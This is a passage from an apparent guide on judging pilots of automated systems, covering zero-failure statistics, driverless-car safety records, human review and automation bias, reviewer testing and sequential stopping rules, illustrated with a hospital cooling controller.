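The hospital's running score works because ceiling breaches are common enough to count. An operating theatre counts as overheated when its temperature stays 2°C above the ceiling for ten minutes. This is much rarer, and the pilot will probably end without a case. Ninety-one days without overheating would support a much weaker claim than that the learned controller is safe.

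### The rule of three

Suppose the controller has the same chance p of overheating a theatre on every day it runs, and the days are independent. The chance of n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can then ask how high p would have to be for a clean record to happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for any n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths.

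The patient numbers in the table are the sizes of Utah's early stages.

| Record without a failure | Highest rate still compatible | What that rate would mean in wider use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 days of the cooling plant | 3.3% of days, or one failure a month | 12 failures a year |
| 100 patients | 3% | 3,000 of 100,000 patients harmed |
| 250 patients | 1.2% | 1,200 of 100,000 |
| 1,250 patients | 0.24% | 240 of 100,000 |

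The true rates may be far lower than these limits. But a clean record is only weak evidence that a controller isn't quite bad. A controller that overheated a theatre once every 131 days on average would have a 50% chance of completing the pilot without a failure.

By the same rule, to show that failures happen no more than once in a given period, the hospital needs to go about three times that long without one. If the old rules let a theatre overheat once every ten years, the hospital would need about 30 years without overheating to show that the learned controller was no worse.

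The formula treats every day as an equal test, which makes the record look stronger than it is. Theatres are most likely to overheat in hot weather. If only four of the 91 days went above 32°C, the hospital has tested the system on only four hot days. The 3/n approximation is too inaccurate for such a small number, and the exact formula gives a possible failure rate of up to 53% on hot days.

People can also make the opposite mistake and overstate the risk by adding limits together. Suppose the hospital lists five ways a theatre could overheat and sees none of them in 91 days. Adding five separate limits of 3/91 gives about 16% of days, but because the pilot had no failures of any kind, the limit for all five combined is still 3/91, or 3.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounded pessimism.

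Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in further decisions, and that it is better to state prior knowledge openly. Suppose an engineer who knows similar plants treats her knowledge as equivalent to having seen one failure in 1,000 days. After 91 days without a failure, her estimate is one in 1,091. A sceptic who starts from one in 50 moves to one in 141. Such estimates are a more sensible basis for a budget than the highest failure rate compatible with the pilot's results, but the engineer and the sceptic still disagree widely because the pilot adds so little to what each believed beforehand.

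### The miles needed to compare deaths

Road deaths are so rare per mile that the same calculation produces very long distances. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

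Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Once deaths occur, a fleet must drive much farther to demonstrate its safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference. They concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test-driving before release.

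The death rate for human drivers has changed little since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so the distance that would have to be driven without a death is roughly 215 to 270 million miles.

### What the driverless record can now support

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It did so by running a taxi service, so the evidence that would ideally have justified the release was only available afterward.

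The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million of those miles. It compares Waymo's crash rates with rates derived from police reports and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly.

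Waymo has since applied the same methods to its full mileage. Based on its figures, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a death or serious injury over the same distance in the same areas, while its own cars had three. A count of three is consistent with a reduction of 85% to 99%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, used a broader definition of a crash and found a smaller but still large difference. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall rate was 4% higher.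 No other company discloses its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for Waymo's competitors.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together. At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths in 271 million miles, but would have one or none about 20% of the time. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that it was any safer. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it could reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, but the 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

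A percentage can be misleading when the count is zero. For example, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in deaths and serious injuries in three cities, where it recorded none.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
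| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles result is strong because human drivers would almost never drive that far without a serious crash. In Atlanta, they would cover Waymo's distance without one about 15% of the time, and by the rule of three, Waymo's serious-crash rate there could still be higher than theirs.

These comparisons cover only the conditions the cars have driven in. Waymo's cities have little snow, and its human benchmarks exclude freeways. The totals also combine results from successive versions of the software.

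In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that overall crash rates can hide a shift in risk from one group to another. Waymo's figures don't show such a shift towards people outside cars, since injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists. But no one can check for a shift if a pilot publishes only a total.

### Counting near misses

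Evaluators can learn faster from a pilot by counting an event that is more common than the harm. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. He estimated that 100 cars could drive the necessary distance in a year.

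The hospital could count the days on which a theatre comes within half a degree of the hard limit. Suppose the old rules produced 20 such near misses for every overheated theatre. If the learned controller had no near misses in 91 days and the ratio stayed the same, the upper bound on the rate of overheating would fall from one failure in 30 days to one in about 600. If the learned controller's ratio were only five to one, the bound would be one in about 150.

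The weakness is that a new system can change the ratio of minor events to serious ones. In Waymo's earlier study of 7.1 million miles, police-reported crashes were 55% below the human rate and injury crashes were 80% below it, so using police-reported crashes to estimate injury crashes would have understated the benefit. A changed ratio could also hide a danger. A controller that keeps temperatures steady until a sensor fails would have no near misses before its first overheated theatre. The hospital could measure the new ratio only after several of the failures it wants to avoid.

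### Simulation and staged faults

Engineers can create some rare conditions instead of waiting for them. The hospital could simulate the hottest week of the past 30 years. It could also disconnect a sensor on a mild morning and check that the monitor returns control to the old rules. Twenty such disconnections would teach it more about lost sensors than several quiet summers. Even if all 20 handovers succeeded, though, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the exact formula that the rule of three approximates.

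A bigger weakness is that testers can stage only the faults someone has thought of. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on risk assessment, places events without precedent at the far end of the risk curve, where death tolls are highest. Someone listing test scenarios could easily leave out the Cruise crash, in which another car threw a pedestrian into the taxi's path.

Some simulators generate varied traffic instead of running a fixed list of scenarios. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 test runs of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated vehicle crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate for human drivers. But the simulator gave the software the correct positions of surrounding objects, so the test could not reveal mistakes in detecting them.

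### Approval up to a stated volume

If the evidence can only come from real use, an organisation can limit how many people are exposed to the risk while it gathers that evidence. It can approve a stated number of cases at a time, and approve a larger number only if the previous cases have a good record. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for driverless cars, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence comes in.

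An organisation can use the rule of three to set the size of each stage. After n cases without serious harm, up to about 3m/n people could come to serious harm in the next m cases. If the organisation won't risk harming more than three people in a stage, that stage should include no more cases than all the earlier stages combined, so the total can at most double each time. A pilot that starts with 250 patients would pass 100,000 after nine doublings. Going straight from 1,250 patients to another 100,000 would risk serious harm to up to about 240 people.

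Using a clean record from one stage to justify the next works poorly for slow harm. A patient who stays on an outdated medicine may become ill long after the next stage has started, so only patients whom the organisation has followed for long enough should count towards the record. This approach also works poorly when one fault affects everyone at once. A bad software update could reach 100,000 patients in an afternoon, and the clean record would cover only the previous version.

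The hospital has only one plant, but it can expand the pilot by temperature. It could let the learned controller run on days with a forecast below 28°C, then raise the limit by two degrees each time it completes 30 clean days in the hottest permitted range. Reaching the hottest days might take several summers. The delay would probably sacrifice little of the savings, because BCOOLER saved most in cool weather.

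### How to report that nothing happened

Analysts who review industrial hazards sometimes hear that a failure has a rate of zero because it has never happened, according to *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (2011), a paper for a conference on chemical process safety. A pilot report invites the same conclusion if it says only that there were no incidents. The hospital's report could instead read:

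In 91 days under the learned controller, between May and October, no operating theatre stayed 2°C above its temperature ceiling for ten minutes. This record is compatible with a true rate of up to about one such failure a month. Only four of those days went above 32°C, so we know very little about how the controller performs in hot weather. The monitor returned control to the old rules on six days, and we do not know what would have happened if it had not. The old rules let a theatre overheat once in the past ten years, so this pilot was too short to show whether the learned controller is better or worse at preventing such failures.

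The report should include the six fallbacks because the monitor may have prevented a failure that the controller would have caused. It should also give the share of temperature readings that were missing, since a failure could have gone undetected during those gaps.

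## How human supervision changes what a pilot measures

The six fallbacks make it hard to tell how the hospital's controller would behave on its own, and its human supervisors make it harder. Supervisors correct the system during a pilot, so the results reflect the system and its supervisors together. But the organisation often has to decide whether to run the system with less supervision.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month, ten of them bad, and reviewers check every decision and correct eight of the bad ones. The other two take effect, so the pilot's reported error rate is 0.2%. If the organisation then removes the reviewers, all ten bad decisions take effect each month and the error rate rises fivefold to 1%, although the system hasn't changed.

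Supervision can also hide a system's merits. The hospital's operators might turn the water colder whenever the afternoon looks hot. This would prevent some breaches, but the extra electricity would reduce the saving recorded for the learned controller. The pilot could record a 3% saving and no overheated theatres, when the controller alone would have saved 6% and overheated one theatre.

### Four forms of supervision

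*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common classification in which a person is "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (intervening in exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). The meaning of a pilot's results also depends on whether people review decisions before or after the system acts, and on how many they review.

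| Form | What its results can support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision before action | How often bad decisions get past the system and the reviewer together | What would happen without the reviewer |
| Review of every decision afterwards | How the system's own decisions turn out | Errors that reviewers don't recognise |
| Review of a random sample afterwards | A rough estimate of the system's error rate | Rare errors, and most individual bad decisions |
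| Monitoring with power to intervene | Whether the system and an alert person together avoid visible trouble | Slow or hidden errors, and what would have happened without each intervention |

When people approve a system's proposals, an organisation can learn more about the system itself if the software stores each proposal before anyone changes it. An analyst can then compare the proposals with the final decisions, but nobody finds out what would have happened if a rejected proposal had been carried out.

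Utah's agreement with Doctronic starts with human approval of decisions before they take effect, then moves to review afterwards, and then to review of only a sample. The state therefore has to approve each move to lighter supervision using results collected under closer supervision.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of decisions that reviewers change. Supporters of a system like to cite a low one as proof of quality, but inattentive reviewers also produce a low rate. The rate is

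r = ec + (1 − e)w

where e is the share of the system's decisions that are bad, c the share of bad decisions that reviewers catch, and w the share of good decisions that they wrongly change. Suppose reviewers change eight decisions in 1,000 and never change a good one.

| Share of bad decisions that reviewers catch | Bad decisions the system makes | Bad decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 2 |
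| 40% | 20 | 12 |
| 20% | 40 | 32 |
| 10% | 80 | 72 |

All four rows produce the same eight overrides, so the override count alone can't distinguish them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that approval records have the same problem if they contain only "accept" or "reject", because nobody can tell whether a result was checked or rubber-stamped.

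A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight and recommends also reading individual cases. If the reviewers in the first row also wrongly changed 1% of the good decisions, they would make about ten more overrides, and most of their changes would be mistakes. Someone independent therefore has to check a sample of the overrides too.

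### Measuring the reviewers

Time per case and workload can reveal reviews that nobody could have done properly. A caseworker who approves a 20-page file in five seconds hasn't read it, but spending ten minutes on it doesn't prove that they have. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's.

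Reviewers' performance can decline during long shifts. CASRA (2018), an aviation security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners detected fewer prohibited items after ten minutes when their workload was high. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods.

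The most direct way to test reviewers is to insert errors deliberately and count how many they catch. Airports have done this for years by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 inserted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener. An organisation that only wants a team average can pool everyone's results and needs far fewer images per person.

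Airport screeners who detected more of the projected images also detected more of the real items that testers tried to smuggle through. But on average they caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the projected images. Inserted errors can therefore make reviewers look better than they are. Some projected images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise images they see repeatedly. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

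Inserting too many errors also makes the test unrealistic, because people miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect in people labelling data, who in one experiment missed over half of the positive items when 10% of all items were positive. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors when one case in ten contains a planted error may catch a smaller share when one in 100 is bad.

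An organisation that has measured its reviewers' catch rate can use their correct overrides to estimate how many bad decisions the system makes. If reviewers correctly override eight decisions in 1,000 and catch 80% of inserted errors, the system probably makes about ten bad decisions per 1,000. It makes more if the inserted errors are easier to catch than the real ones.

### Experiments on automation bias

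Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice.

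If the planted errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. But the comparison group received correct advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial could not separate the two because it had no group working without AI.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the same pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI, which helps separate errors due to automation bias from errors they also made on their own. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it.

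The AI clearly helped these pathologists, since with its assistance they corrected 477 diagnoses and got only 32 wrong that they had previously got right. As supervisors, though, they caught at most 27 of the AI's 120 errors (23%). Training them to be more sceptical would have done little for the 81 cases they also got wrong without its help.

In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and right advice corrected a wrong one in 29. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

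*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effects were much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

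Other studies have found the opposite problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both military cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer. These weaknesses are a good reason to doubt the most alarming figures, though the doctors in Pakistan were professionals too.

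The catch rate also depends on what reviewers see. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors. The half who saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light beside each piece of advice scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9). A pilot that gives reviewers such warnings would therefore overstate how well they'd do if the warnings were dropped at rollout.

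Reviewers' decisions also change as they get used to a system. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) divide the total effect of algorithmic assistance into an immediate effect, on the first use, and a habituation effect from repeated use. If assistance raises accuracy by five points and habituation takes away four, a short pilot will measure a gain of nearly five points when the lasting gain is one. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with such changes. They propose having some staff use the system throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at different, randomly chosen times.

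Staff who stop using the system also reveal the skilling effect, Wang and Baiocchi's term for the change in how people perform without a system after relying on it. The hospital's coin toss keeps its operators in practice with the old rules. After expansion, they could go months without running the plant by those rules and then have to do so during a heatwave.

### What a smaller sample misses

Reviewing fewer decisions saves work, but reviewers can only catch bad decisions in the sample. If they review a share s of the 1,000 monthly decisions, they catch 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 × s bad ones on average, and the chance that they catch none is (1 − 0.008s)¹⁰⁰⁰.

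| Share reviewed | Bad decisions caught a month | Bad decisions missed | Chance of a month with no catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 9.2 | 45% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 9.6 | 67% |

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month, ten of them bad, and reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in the decisions they check. Reviewers who check a 5% sample will find no errors in two months out of three. If the error rate tripled to 3%, they would still find none 30% of the time. By the rule of three, adjusted for missed errors, finding no errors in a month's 10% sample is compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%. For a 5% sample, the limit is over 7%.

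An organisation can get more from the same review effort by sending reviewers the cases the system is least sure about. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Two AI systems had nearly the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, the first had to pass 39.2% of its cases to a person and the second only 29.6%, presumably because the second system's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

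People may be least able to correct the system on cases where it is uncertain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted the wrong answers more than half the time. Reviewing only uncertain cases also can't show how often the system is wrong overall, so some cases should still be chosen for review at random.

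### When to reduce supervision and when to restore it

Factories faced the same choice long ago. As Hryniewicz (2011) explains in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, the engineer Harold Dodge proposed a simple rule in 1943. Inspectors check every item until they have seen i good ones in a row. They then check only a random fraction f, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a defect. In the long run, they inspect a share

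F = f / (f + (1 − f)qⁱ)

of all items, where q is the chance that an inspected item shows no defect. Suppose an organisation requires a clean run of 100 decisions before it reduces review to 10%, and its reviewers catch 80% of bad decisions.

| True share of bad decisions | Chance that the first 100 pass without a catch | Long-run share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 85% | 12% |
| 1% | 45% | 20% |
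| 3% | 9% | 56% |
| 5% | 2% | 87% |

The rule adjusts the amount of review without a meeting. But if a 1% error rate is unacceptable, a run of 100 decisions is too short, because a system with that error rate passes almost half the time. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a run of about 375 decisions.

Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), adapted from US military procedures, inspectors return to full inspection if the production process changes significantly or stops for more than three operating days. During full inspection, a second person rechecks a sample of the items the inspectors passed, and the count restarts if that person finds a defect. The customer can also require inspection of every item for defects that could endanger people.

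Factory inspection rules only partly suit automated decisions. ASTM requires a stable process and quick inspection, but suppliers update software and some errors take months to appear. Hryniewicz criticises Dodge's rule because returning to full inspection after every defect disrupts the organisation. Later versions of the rule tolerate an isolated defect, which is reasonable for a spelling mistake in a letter but not for a wrongly renewed prescription for a blood thinner.

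### Supervising the cooling plant

The controller proposes a setting every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so an operator who had to approve them all would soon approve them without looking. Suppose about 20 proposals a day change the water temperature by more than half a degree. The hospital could run the learned controller every day in April, before the 182-day comparison starts, and require an operator's approval for each of these larger changes. A change would count as bad if it left too little spare cooling for the day's forecast.

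The software would also insert 40 bad proposals during the month and keep them from reaching the plant even if the operator approved them. From May, operators would watch the alarms and be able to intervene, and an engineer would review two randomly chosen changes each morning.

| | Condition for reducing supervision | Condition for restoring approval of each larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 375 larger changes in a row with none that operators judge bad | One bad change in the daily sample |
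| Reviewers | At least 32 of the 40 inserted errors caught | Fewer than six of ten inserted errors caught in a month |
| Software and equipment | No change during the run | A software update or a new chiller |
| Failure triggers | No suspension in force | The controller restarts after a suspension |

A controller that makes 0.2% bad changes would have about a 75% chance of completing the run within April's 600 changes. If 1% of its changes were bad, it would have a 14% chance. That is higher than 5% because the controller can start a new run after each failure. The test of the operators is also imprecise. If they catch 32 of the 40 errors, their true catch rate could be from about 65% to 90%.

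The morning sample adds only a little protection. If 1% of the larger changes were bad, the engineer would still have a 23% chance of finding no bad ones in all 91 days under the learned controller. The hospital would have to rely mainly on the theatre temperature limits and the other triggers. April is also too cool to test the operators' judgement in a heatwave, so the hospital should restore approval on the first few days above 28°C.

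The comparison should exclude April's electricity use, because operators would be rejecting some of the controller's changes that month. From May, the plant would run under the supervision that the hospital intends to keep. Days on which the hospital has to restore operator approval still count towards the result, but if they make up more than, say, a quarter of the total, a go decision should cover only a controller under close supervision.

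### Counting the cost of review

Supporters of a system may object that full review removes the benefit the pilot is testing. Software meant to save doctors' time can't save any while a doctor rereads every case. Review can also lower quality. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes research in which adding a human check made results significantly worse on tasks where AI alone did better than people. A fully supervised pilot could therefore lead to a false stop.

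The objection is right about supervision that will end with the pilot. That supervision is a cost of testing, like the extra electricity meters, and the organisation shouldn't charge it to the system. Supervision that will continue is a running cost and belongs in the success metric. Supporters will be tempted to call all supervision temporary, so the calculation should use the lightest level the system has already qualified for, not the level its supplier expects next year.

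How well staff review cases affects a pilot's results as well as its cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags possible mistakes in US food benefits. Reviewing only the flagged cases lets 21 jurisdictions reach their target if staff correct every real error the software flags, but only 17 if they correct 60% of them. Staff also spend time on failed corrections and on the 20% of flags that are false.

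The cooling plant's electricity saving doesn't depend on reducing the operators' work, but their time still costs money. At £30 an hour, spending one minute approving each of 20 larger changes a day costs £3,650 a year. That is 0.9% of the £400,000 electricity bill, so the smallest worthwhile saving rises from 5% to 5.9%. Spending half a minute on every five-minute proposal would cost about £26,000 a year and raise it to 11.6%. The morning sample of two raises it only to 5.1%. A controller that truly saves 5.5% is worth having with the morning sample, but loses money if operators have to approve every larger change.

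## When to review the evidence and who decides

The hospital now knows how large a saving it needs, but it hasn't yet set out in its plan who will compare the results with that figure, or when. At a decision point, somebody has to choose whether to proceed with, amend or stop the pilot. A monthly meeting whose members can note the figures and move on without choosing serves only to report progress.

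The hospital should make its final decision on the 182nd day of data or on 30 November, whichever comes first. If 30 November comes first, the body decides with the data it has. A fixed date alone, such as the end of October, would leave too little data if the controller had been suspended for five weeks of the summer. But if the hospital always waited for 182 days of data, repeated suspensions could extend the pilot into the following year.

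### The cost of looking repeatedly

Managers will want to see results before October, and they may want to expand as soon as the saving is statistically significant. Each additional test makes a false positive more likely. The usual figures come from a table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, which draws on work by the statistician Stuart Pocock. When two treatments are really the same and each test uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% with one test, 8% with two equally spaced tests, 11% with three, 14% with five and 37% with 100. A manager who tested the results after each of the hospital's 91 pairs of days would therefore have a false-positive rate of more than a third.

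Half of these false positives would favour the learned controller and half the old rules, so three looks would raise the hospital's risk of expanding a useless controller from 2.5% to about 5.5%.

The rate would climb faster if each look used entirely new data. Five independent tests would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. Lakens explains in *Sequential Analysis* that the second look includes all the data from the first, so the results tend to agree and the error rate grows more slowly.

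Looking at the results does no harm if nobody acts on them. The hospital can also check its failure triggers every day, because it set the running score for ceiling breaches to allow for daily checks.

### Limits for planned looks

Group-sequential limits keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single look would need. The hospital fixes the number of looks in advance. At each one, an analyst divides the measured saving by its standard error, and the result has to exceed that look's limit, which would be 1.96 if there were only one look.

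Pocock's method uses the same limit every time, which for three looks is 2.29, according to course slides from the University of Washington (2023). The method of Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming starts with a very high limit and lowers it. For three equally spaced looks, the limit at look k is

2.00 × √(3/k)

or 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00. The hospital could look on days 60, 120 and 182.

| | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 182 |
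|---|---|---|---|
| Days per controller | 30 | 60 | 91 |
| Standard error of the saving | 3.1 points | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| O'Brien–Fleming limit | 3.47 | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| Measured saving needed | 10.8% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Chance that a true 5% saving has passed by then | 3% | 43% | 80% |
| Pocock limit | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Measured saving needed | 7.1% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Chance that a true 5% saving has passed by then | 25% | 53% | 74% |

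The O'Brien–Fleming limits amount to a fixed requirement for the accumulated difference, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, which gives the formulas for both methods. Each required saving multiplied by the number of days per controller is about 325. A controller can reach that total quickly with a very large saving or slowly with a modest one.

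Pocock's method makes an early go decision more likely than O'Brien–Fleming does, but it requires stronger evidence at the final review. If the hospital measures a 4% saving in October, the controller passes under O'Brien–Fleming and fails under Pocock, even though the same 4% would have passed if there had been no earlier reviews. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* says many clinicians find this result hard to accept, and it favors limits that start strict and then relax.

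A simpler rule, named after Haybittle and Peto, requires a p-value below 0.001 at every early look and the usual 0.05 at the end. It is easy to remember but can lead to odd decisions. A saving of 7% on day 120 would fall just short of the 7.2% required, but if the saving then dropped to 3.6% by October, the controller would pass. It is hard to see how anyone unconvinced by the stronger result could be convinced by the weaker one, an objection raised in the University of Washington's slides.

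*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers can change the number and timing of looks if they have specified a spending function, a formula for how much of the 5% they may use by each stage. The O'Brien–Fleming limits use about 0.05 percentage points at the first look and a total of about 1.4 by the second, leaving most of the 5% for the end.

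These looks require little extra data under O'Brien–Fleming limits. To restore 80% power, the hospital would need to extend the pilot from 91 days per controller to 92 under O'Brien–Fleming, or to 106 under Pocock. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look with O'Brien–Fleming limits raised the maximum sample size from 500 people per group to between 502 and 519.

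The hospital still has good reasons not to expand early, so the early looks are mainly useful for stopping. Day 60 falls at the end of June, before most of the hot weather. On day 60, with 30 days per controller, the confidence interval for the rise in the daily peak extends about 0.4°C either way, so even a controller with no measured rise would fail the temperature guardrail's 0.3°C margin. On day 120, a controller would pass only if its measured rise were no more than about 0.01°C. If the hospital expands on day 60, the measured saving will also almost always be exaggerated, because a controller that truly saves 5% can pass then only if it appears to save more than 10%.

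### Intervals that allow a look at any time

Some organisations can't limit themselves to three looks, for example because the supplier's dashboard displays the saving every morning. A confidence sequence, which the statisticians Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967, gives an interval for each day, and in at least 95% of pilots every one of those intervals contains the true saving. The hospital can therefore check the saving and stop the pilot whenever it likes without raising its error rate above 5%.

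The intervals have to be wider to allow for all those looks. One common version gives the distance on either side of the measured saving as

17% × √[(1 + 1/m) × ln((m + 1)/0.0025) / n]

where n is the number of completed pairs of days, 17% is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, and 0.0025 is the square of the 5% error rate. Setting m to 8n/91 makes the interval about as narrow as possible, relative to an ordinary one, at the planned end of the pilot.

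The interval extends 9.8 percentage points either way on day 60, 6.7 points on day 120 and 5.4 points on day 182, the last day. An ordinary interval would extend 3.5 points on day 182. With the wider interval, the hospital would have only about a 41% chance of finding a significant saving on the last day if a controller truly saves 5%. It would need to run each controller for roughly 170 days to raise that chance to 80%.

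The extra data this requires is hard to justify for a hospital that can agree to review the results three times. The approach makes more sense for a service that handles thousands of cases a week, where extra data is easy to collect and a manager may need to act on any day.

### Stopping when success has become unlikely

A pilot is futile when it has little chance of reaching a go decision, even if the rest of it goes well. By day 120 the hospital has two-thirds of its data and can calculate how likely the final saving is to reach 3.6%. That likelihood depends on how the controller performs from then on, so the table shows it under two assumptions, one hopeful and one that the results so far will continue.

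| Saving measured by day 120 | Chance of a go if the true saving is 5% | Chance of a go if the true saving equals the measured one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 12% | 1% |
| 2% | 30% | 7% |
| 3% | 54% | 29% |

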